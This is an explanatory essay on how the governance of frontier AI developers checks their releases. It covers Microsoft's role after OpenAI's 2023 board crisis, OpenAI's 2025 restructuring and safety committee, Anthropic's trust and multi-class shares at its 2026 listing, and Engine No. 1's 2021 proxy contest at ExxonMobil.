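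Even a board free of investors needs the support of its staff to stop a dangerous project. OpenAI's directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. A board that halted one release and published the test results behind its decision might win far more support from staff.

### Microsoft and the choice of directors

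Once Altman's return looked likely, the dispute shifted to who would oversee him. On 21 November he exchanged messages about possible directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, its president, Brad Smith, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott. The court first released the messages with the candidates' names redacted, and the names became public at the trial in May 2026. GeekWire reported that Scott answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following year.

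Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that a profit-making giant was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit", according to California Insider. In court, Nadella said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Microsoft's contract gave it no say over the board, but the messages suggest that in practice it had something closer to a right to be consulted than a veto. Summers joined the board although Smith had called him "too risky", and D'Angelo kept his seat despite having voted for the dismissal. But Altman showed Microsoft a lot of deference, asking its executives whether they could "live with" the proposed board before he accepted it.

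Microsoft was protecting its commercial interests. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded two of its teams working on long-term risks.

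No court has ruled on whether Microsoft did anything wrong. In January 2026 the judge in Musk's lawsuit let a jury hear the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, because Microsoft's executives might have known that its investments were helping them do so. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide the claim against Microsoft, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

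### The dispute over why the board acted

The directors who dismissed Altman cited concerns about both his honesty and safety. At their request, Sutskever had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Sutskever had been thinking about such concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley complained of lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony. She said the directors had real doubts that they could trust what Altman told them. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board.

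An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal, and that his conduct did not require it. The firm worked for the board that replaced the one that dismissed him. OpenAI never published a full written report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

The two explanations are closely related, because directors depend on managers for most of what they know about safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. If she is right, the breakdown in trust was also a failure of AI risk oversight, even if no director thought a particular model was dangerous that week. Otherwise, the board lost most of its authority over a dispute that had little to do with safety. The public evidence shows that the directors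 believed they were being misled, but it does not settle whether they were right.

### The observer seat and the law on shared directors

After the crisis, Microsoft wanted a more formal role at OpenAI. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, relayed reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft instead became a board observer, represented by one of its executives, Dee Templeton.

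Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. It told OpenAI in a letter that the new board had made "significant progress" and that the role was no longer necessary, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). By then, antitrust regulators had begun to look into the arrangement, including the US Federal Trade Commission, which was studying partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Apple, which had been expected to take a similar role, dropped its plan at the same time, according to Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024). Both the board's progress and the regulators' scrutiny may have influenced Microsoft, but Apple had not spent eight months observing the board, so its withdrawal makes the regulators look more important than Microsoft suggested in its letter.

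Section 8 of the US Clayton Act of 1914 forbids the same person to be a director or officer of two competing companies if both are above a certain size, which the government adjusts each year. There are exceptions when the sales on which they compete are small, for example less than 2% of either company's total. A violation doesn't require proof that the shared director passed on a secret or that customers paid more. The usual remedy is for the person to leave one of the boards. US agencies also interpret the law as covering a firm that places two different people on competing boards to represent it.

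Section 8's wording does not obviously cover Microsoft's observer seat, because an observer is neither a director nor an officer. The agencies have argued that companies should not be able to avoid the rule by using observers, who may see the same confidential plans as directors. The investors who best understand a frontier AI developer's technology are often technology companies with competing products, so Section 8 tends to keep them out of the boardroom and leave it to investors who know less about the models.

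### SoftBank's condition

OpenAI's leaders had wanted to change the structure well before the crisis. In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft plans whose aims included removing the nonprofit "from formal control". The crisis gave investors a good reason to want the same change, because a board that had no duty to them had put their money at risk in an afternoon. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace the capped-profit structure.

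SoftBank, which had made its 2017 investment in Uber depend on governance changes, then led a new round of investment in OpenAI on the condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring by the end of 2025. The restructuring needed Microsoft's consent under the 2019 contract. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. That was true of the board, but Microsoft could still block the restructuring by withholding its consent, and OpenAI would then lose SoftBank's money.

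The deadline probably strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, because OpenAI needed a deal by December. The two companies argued over how large a share Microsoft should get in exchange for its old rights, which depended largely on what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The companies settled on 32.5%, which fell to 27% after SoftBank's funding round created new shares. People Matters reported that Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion.

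State attorneys general supervise charities, so SoftBank and Microsoft could not decide the outcome of OpenAI's restructuring alone. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with its assets in California, and the attorney general of either state could have sued to stop the deal. Under OpenAI's earlier proposals, the nonprofit would mainly have made grants and had little control over the business. OpenAI dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. Investors got the conventional shares they wanted, but the attorneys general, who had no financial stake in the company, kept the nonprofit in control of it.

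### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in it.

| | November 2023 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation, which appoints and removes every director |
| Microsoft's profit | Capped | No cap |
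| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must confirm it |
| Microsoft's rights to the technology | End with AGI | Run until 2032, whatever the panel decides |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | OpenAI may buy elsewhere, but has promised Microsoft $250 billion |
| Stopping a release | Only the board's general authority | The safety committee has an explicit power |

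The Foundation's power over directors comes from a memorandum with California's attorney general (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) and does not depend on how many shares it owns. It therefore remains even though later funding appears to have reduced the Foundation's stake and Microsoft's to a little under a quarter each. Under the agreements with the two states, the company's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This goes further than the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires.

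The same memorandum strengthened the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, on which investors have no vote. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Whether the nonprofit got a fair price is disputed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that in both 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the Foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. The nonprofit's board clearly lost its power to end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring AGI.

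### The safety committee in practice

In an earlier example, testers wanted six more weeks before a launch. At OpenAI, their findings would go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's safety committee could overrule a decision to launch, provided it heard about the findings in time and had the expertise to judge them. It would be in a better position than the directors were in 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Halting one release is also a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and the staff could accept it without feeling that the company was under attack.

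The committee's independence is harder to judge. Most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so if they used their power to remove the company's directors, they would largely be removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, which is meant to reduce this problem.

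In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, as a director. He joined the committee and attends meetings of the company's board as an observer. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of humans losing control of AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. An investor who hoped to sell shares soon would be very unlikely to choose a director who would publish that on joining.

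Aprill also pointed out that companies like OpenAI do not have to disclose much about how they are governed. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what part, if any, the committee played in decisions such as OpenAI's shelving of its GPT-6.1 Astra model that same month. The power to halt releases might work mainly by making managers more careful before they ask for approval, or it might hardly matter, and outsiders would see much the same thing in either case.

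### Investors' position at the end of 2026

Microsoft has less influence over OpenAI than it did during the crisis. Six days after the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, and by May 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had amended their contract so that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive, according to GeekWire. If OpenAI's board angered Microsoft today, the company could turn to other suppliers. But it would still need enormous amounts of new money, and whoever provided it could set conditions, as SoftBank did.

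The stock market is one possible source. OpenAI filed confidential papers for a public offering in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion. It had not decided on timing and said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman ruled out an offering that year (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI first had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. OpenAI had not announced a date by early December.

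A public offering would not by itself give new shareholders the usual power to elect directors, because the Foundation would still appoint all of them. But new shareholders could sell their shares, and a falling share price would shrink the savings of employees who own stock. If the safety committee halted an important release, many of the people who signed the letter in 2023 could see the same day how much money the decision had cost them.

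## Anthropic, 2023 to 2026: shares that carry little or no say over the board

Anthropic, the frontier AI developer that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price of $83 a share that valued the company at roughly $1.4 trillion. Buyers of those shares normally cannot choose any of its seven directors. A trust with no financial interest in the company chooses four, though it needs a board committee's consent for one of them. Anthropic's seven founders control the vote on the other three.

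In 2020, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which had kept investors off its board by putting a nonprofit in charge of the business. Anthropic raised money as an ordinary company with shareholders, but it changed the rights attached to each kind of share.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic explained in 2023 that directors have strong reasons to put shareholders' financial interests first, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. It added that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company but the general public cannot, even though advanced AI might do the public enormous harm. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh the public's interests against profit, but nobody outside the company could make them do so. Anthropic therefore created a shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold them to it.

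The trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim rather than looking after property for particular people, as most trusts do. Its aim, like the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has places for five trustees. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which gives it the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. It cannot sell this stock, and the stock gives it no share of the profits.

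The trust acquired its right to elect directors in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the plan, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised agreed amounts of money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years in any case. It thought a young company works better with few people to consult, and that checks become more important as the company's effects on society grow.

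Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can request any information they reasonably need, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. Anthropic must also notify them before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else as one of these steps. Anthropic calls these rights to notice "protective provisions", although a venture investor's protective provisions usually require the investor's consent.

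By October 2026, the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was vacant. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, whereas the original five included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees could make up for this by choosing directors who understand the technology, but they would need to be able to judge which candidates do.

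### Changing and enforcing the trust

The trustees and Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust by agreement. Until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of directors, they could also agree changes with the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows. Anthropic described this route as a failsafe, because the trust was an experiment and might not work.

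Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement until it filed for its public offering, so for three years outsiders could not tell how secure the trust was. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, even though they are largely the people it is supposed to check.

Outside shareholders would also find it very hard to enforce the agreement. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that they can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. At the offering price, such a stake would probably cost around $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold.

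### The investors' seat

When Anthropic created the trust's special stock, it also gave investors who bought shares in its 2023 Series C funding round or later rounds the right to elect one director.

loops reconstructed the board from the company's charter in October 2026, shortly before the offering. Holders of common stock elected two directors, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The trust had four seats, and had filled three of them with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The trust therefore had the right to a majority of the board without actually having one. Its directors held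 three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Razavi had one vote, but the charter gave her some additional influence. If the company issued certain new shares without her approval, existing investors could claim compensation for the dilution of their stakes. An earlier version of the charter had required either 61% of the directors or the investors' own director to approve certain decisions. A private agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether any of them related to safety.

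Yasmin Razavi kept a seat after the offering. *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi* (Ciobanu, 2026), a Romanian profile, described her as the only outside investor left on the board. But no seat now belongs to investors as a group. A Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), reported that shareholders in general would elect the two Amodeis and one other person, whom Anthropic had not yet named. Razavi most likely took that third seat, and if so, she needs the founders' support to keep it.

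### Five classes of shares

The terms appear on the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Anthropic describes its structure there as "novel". It offered only Class A shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | One per share | Yes |
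| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of directors | No |

The founders' share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many Class A shares exist. Even if every Class A shareholder votes against one of the founders' candidates, the candidate wins by 50.1% to 49.9%. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, noted that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the founders' vote, so any four of them can control three board seats. The founders' vote can also defeat any shareholder proposal, much as founders' votes can at Alphabet and Meta.

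Together, the founders own only about a tenth of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and each could give away as much as 98% and still have a say in how the controlling share votes.

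### The seventh seat and a divided vote

The trust's majority is weaker than a four-to-three split suggests. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The Associated Press expected the founders to control the committee. Each side can therefore be sure of three seats, and the two must agree on the seventh.

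The nominating committees of listed companies normally consist of independent directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, exempts any "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust has so much power over its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee, according to a Reuters report cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That committee limits the trust's power over the board.

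Public shareholders can decide a board seat only if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the founders' share. Its votes are then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split three to three over a director whom 70% of Class A votes supported, 70% of the founders' share would also count in favour, and the director would win.

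This should seldom happen, because seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority unless someone abstains. But a serious dispute about safety is one of the things most likely to divide the founders. If they failed to reach a majority, investors would settle a disagreement that Anthropic built this structure to keep away from them.

The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining in their joint company. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors in the ordinary way, but the board would change to staggered three-year terms, so replacing all three would take several years. The trust's share has no expiry date, so public shareholders would not elect a majority of the board even after the founders have gone.

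### Why investors accepted these terms

Delaware law requires shareholders to vote on a charter change like this, so the founders could not give themselves voting control on their own. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the new class of shares before the offering. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had not had extra votes before, and that the aim was to help protect them from outside shareholders.

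Existing investors had good reasons to agree. They held one board seat out of seven and the trust already had the right to elect a majority, so they were not giving up control. A listing would let them sell shares that had been hard to sell. Opposing popular founders just before the offering could have delayed it and damaged an investor's reputation with other start-ups. Benchmark had agreed to give Uber's founder more power in 2016, when that company was doing well, and Anthropic was doing far better in 2026. In May, investors had put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion.

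Public investors accepted the terms too. Anthropic priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, it announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million, which brought the public sale's total to about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also raised $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

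Some investors may still have wanted a lower price for having so little say. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that public benefit status alone might make some investors discount the shares. Nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the same company with ordinary voting rights, but any discount was too small to stop a record offering.

Buyers of technology shares have become used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Weak shareholder rights may not be the cause, because founders who can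 demand extra votes tend to have companies that already look exceptional. But the figures help explain why a fund manager would not refuse to buy.

### Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as Class A shares but normally no vote. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. The lack of votes therefore reduces their resale value little.

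Competition law is probably one reason for this arrangement. US companies must generally notify regulators before buying a large block of voting shares, but not before buying non-voting shares. A company with neither votes nor a director is also less likely to be accused of controlling a competitor, and Google's Gemini models compete directly with Anthropic's. The founders also had a reason to prefer non-voting shares, because a supplier with a large block of votes could have used it to favour its own cloud business.

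Both companies have other ways to influence Anthropic. They rent it computing power, sell access to Claude to their own cloud customers, and have made part of their funding conditional. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment on an investment site, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, including sums that depend on milestones. Amazon can withhold those sums without a vote if Anthropic misses a target.

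A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic. The staff had required the companies to hand over information about the terms, most of which were not public.

They found that the cloud companies had obtained significant rights to a share of the developers' equity and revenue. The terms varied, but some companies also had rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, so a cloud company could count it first as an investment and later as sales.

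The staff identified three risks to competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other AI companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for a developer to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lacked. The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, and it was about competition rather than safety. But the cost of changing suppliers is relevant to AI risk oversight, because a board that cannot easily change suppliers has to consider what its supplier wants.

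A supplier could use this influence to make a developer more careful. Amazon or Google could refuse to offer a new Claude model to cloud customers until Anthropic had finished certain tests, or make tighter security a condition of supplying chips. They would have some reason to do this, because their customers and reputations would suffer if the model caused harm. But they usually have a commercial interest in wider use of Claude, which increases both the computing power Anthropic needs to rent and the value of its shares.

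### Spending commitments

Anthropic's October prospectus listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). An amended version a week later showed computing commitments of $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, covering those spending commitments would take about 13 years of revenue. Mowshowitz put the company's cash before the offering at $131 billion, and the offering and private sale added nearly $118 billion before fees. Together, these sums are a little over a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

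These commitments may constrain the board more than any shareholder's vote would. If the directors held back a model for six months, public shareholders could not remove them for it, but Anthropic would still have to pay its computing bills without the revenue it had expected. It has enough cash to survive a delay of that length. A much longer delay, or several delays, could force it to raise money from a weak position, and new investors or lenders could then demand conditions, as SoftBank did at OpenAI.

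A long pause would cost Anthropic's suppliers and their investors as well as its own shareholders, because they also depend on Anthropic's spending. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) stresses that people who own no AI stocks can still bear the risks of a downturn. A pension fund that owned Anthropic, Amazon and Google might therefore worry about how a pause would affect all three.

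### Who decides on a contested release

Anthropic's rules for releasing models give most of the power to its managers. Sharma explains that, under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee these decisions. Its two members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, who both held trust seats.

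There is one exception. If Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the same risk, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

In the earlier example of testers who wanted six more weeks, a competitor had already launched. If Anthropic's managers argued that their model would add little to the danger the competitor had created, they would need approval from the board and the trustees. If they argued instead that their safeguards were good enough, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the release themselves. The board could still use its general authority to overrule them if it learned of the disagreement in time.

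The trustees would have even less direct power in that second case. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that they also advise Anthropic's leaders on AI risks, so they could object in private. If that failed, they would have to replace directors, and they can remove only three of the seven by themselves. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot make everyday decisions for the directors or managers and might not be able to remove a majority of the board.

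Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, looked in the prospectus for a rule leaving such decisions to the board, and told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen one. Anthropic has thus given the trust substantial power over who sits on the board without making clear who decides if the trustees, directors and managers disagree about a launch. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has an explicit right to halt a release.

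### Protection from investors, and power for the founders

The best argument for this structure is that investors can't punish Anthropic's directors for caution by voting them out. Anthropic warned buyers that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests over the short, medium or long term. It had already limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly good at cybersecurity, and had chosen not to build image and video generators. An activist fund could easily have campaigned against either decision at an ordinary company.

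The structure also makes a hostile takeover almost impossible. Gadinis compares Anthropic with Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to sell to Elon Musk in 2022 because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Anthropic's directors would be freer to refuse such an offer, and a bidder would also have to persuade the founders and the trust.

The main argument against this arrangement is that it gives so few people so much power. Four founders can decide every general shareholder vote, and their large fortunes depend on the company's growth, even if they plan to give most of the money away. Removing pressure from investors makes a board more careful only if the people who remain in charge are more careful than the investors. Mowshowitz doubts that they are careful enough. On his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow the development of the most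 advanced AI only if the whole industry did, and it expects to lose to competitors unless it can use AI to build better AI. The founders' votes also offer no protection against pressure from competitors. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models, would lead companies like Anthropic to rethink their safeguards.

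The trust is supposed to check the founders as well as the investors, so its independence is crucial. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first group, which he thought might preserve the company's mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Trustees choose their successors, and the company still has a right to be consulted. But unlike most of Anthropic's directors, employees and investors, the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they would not lose money by objecting to a launch.

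In the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, discuss the prospectus and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic's commitment is well protected from public shareholders but much less so from the founders. It would be more durable if the trustees could fill and empty the seventh seat without the consent of a committee that includes a founder, and if they could delay a release without first replacing directors.

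Investors could have asked for both changes before they bought, when Anthropic wanted their money. Some might have opposed the second, because a trust that can stop a launch can also cost them a lot of money. Now that the offering is over, public shareholders can question the company, sue in limited circumstances or sell. Gadinis expects their questions to do some good, because a listed company has to disclose more and wants investors to trust it. But shareholders who dislike the answers cannot vote the directors out.

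## ExxonMobil, 2021: a small fund wins three board seats

On 26 May 2021 shareholders of ExxonMobil, an oil company worth about $265 billion, replaced three of its twelve directors with candidates chosen by a hedge fund called Engine No. 1. The fund had launched less than six months earlier and owned about 0.02% of Exxon's shares. Each share carried one vote, so the fund could win by persuading enough other shareholders. Unlike Anthropic, Exxon had no founders or trust with special voting rights.

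### How a proxy contest works

To start a proxy contest, a shareholder has to notify the company of its candidates months before the annual meeting, by a deadline in the company's bylaws. Engine No. 1 wrote to Exxon's board on 7 December 2020 and nominated four people on 27 January 2021, according to the proxy statement it sent to shareholders (Engine No. 1, 2021). They were Gregory Goff, a former oil executive; Kaisa Hietala, who had run the renewable fuels business of the Finnish refiner Neste; Alexander Karsner, a former US assistant energy secretary; and Anders Runevad, a former head of the wind turbine maker Vestas.

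Many companies settle at this point by offering the fund a seat or two. An adviser to Exxon instead offered Engine No. 1 an early look at some planned announcements and some of the credit for them, but said the company did not intend to meet the fund's candidates. Exxon's lead director said the board wanted people who had run very large companies. Exxon then added three directors of its own choosing, after consulting another investor, D.E. Shaw.

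Each side then solicits votes by sending shareholders a proxy statement, which makes its case, and a proxy card, which works as a ballot. Engine No. 1 budgeted $30 million and hired a firm that expected to assign about 250 people to the work, but it spent about $12.5 million, according to Herbst-Bayliss (2021), *Little Engine No. 1 beat Exxon with just $12.5 million*. It saved money by sending material electronically and concentrating on large institutions, which its candidates could meet by video during the pandemic. Exxon planned to spend $35 million more than in a normal year.

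Engine No. 1's card was white and Exxon's was blue. Only a shareholder's most recent card counted, so someone who voted on the white card and later returned a blue one cancelled their first vote, even if they used the blue card only to withhold support from Exxon's candidates.

The twelve candidates with the most votes won seats. Under this plurality rule, a challenger needs only more votes than the company's weakest candidate, not a majority. Shareholders can change their votes until the polls close. Exxon paused its meeting while voting was still open and reportedly phoned some investors during the break. Anne Simpson of the California pension fund CalPERS had not seen such a pause in three decades, and said it raised a question about "the sanctity of the ballot box", according to The National's *Climate coup at Exxon Mobil’s board that desperate attempts couldn’t avert*. Exxon conceded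 two seats that day and the third after a fuller count.

### The universal proxy card

In 2021, neither side's proxy card let shareholders choose freely among all the candidates. A card generally could not name people who had not agreed to appear in that side's proxy statement, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Universal Proxy Rules* (2021). A challenger seeking a minority of seats could fill the rest of its card with some of the company's candidates, so Engine No. 1 offered its own four and eight of Exxon's, leaving out the four it most wanted to replace. A shareholder who wanted to support both Goff and one of those four could do so only by voting at the meeting.

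The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, changed this for meetings held after 31 August 2022. Each side must now list every candidate on its card, and shareholders can choose any combination. The challenger must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes, but it can do much of this online.

The new card makes it easier to replace one weak director without endorsing the challenger's whole plan. A fund worried about AI could nominate a single expert against the director who chairs the committee responsible for it. Voters still have a tactical choice, as *Disney's Victory in 2024 Proxy Contest* points out. A challenger does best if its supporters vote only for its candidates, because any vote for a company candidate may help that person finish ahead of them.

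### Climate risk as a business risk

Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon's approach to climate change was losing shareholders money. Exxon's returns over three, five and ten years had trailed those of BP, Chevron, Shell and Total, which the fund blamed largely on Exxon's pursuit of higher production at the expense of profit. NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021) reports that Exxon was investing in reserves that would be profitable only if oil sold for more than $87 a barrel, while its competitors' projects broke even at $47 to $60. At $70 a barrel, for example, only the competitors' projects would make money, and either climate policy or an ordinary glut could push the price that low. Even a shareholder who cared nothing about the climate therefore had a financial reason to vote for the fund's candidates.

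Engine No. 1 asked for stricter tests for new spending, executive pay tied more closely to shareholders' returns, a plan that explored clean energy, and directors who knew the energy industry. It made no recommendation on several climate and lobbying proposals on the same ballot.

*What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021), by the law firm Skadden, called this the first board election that "truly turned on" environmental, social and governance issues. The proxy adviser ISS thought the fund's main argument was about operational performance. ISS's view seems to better explain the large investors' votes, since those investors mostly cited strategy and the directors' lack of experience in energy.

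### The investors who decided the vote

Engine No. 1 won early support from three large public pension funds, CalPERS, CalSTRS and the New York State Common Retirement Fund, according to RTTNews' *Engine No. 1 Members Win 2 Board of Director Chairs at Exxon*. But it also needed the index fund managers' votes. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and Westcott, 2021) lists how the main investors voted and what the two leading proxy advisers recommended.

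| Candidate | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | CalPERS | ISS | Glass Lewis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Elected |
| Hietala | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Elected |
| Karsner | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Elected |
| Runevad | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Not elected |

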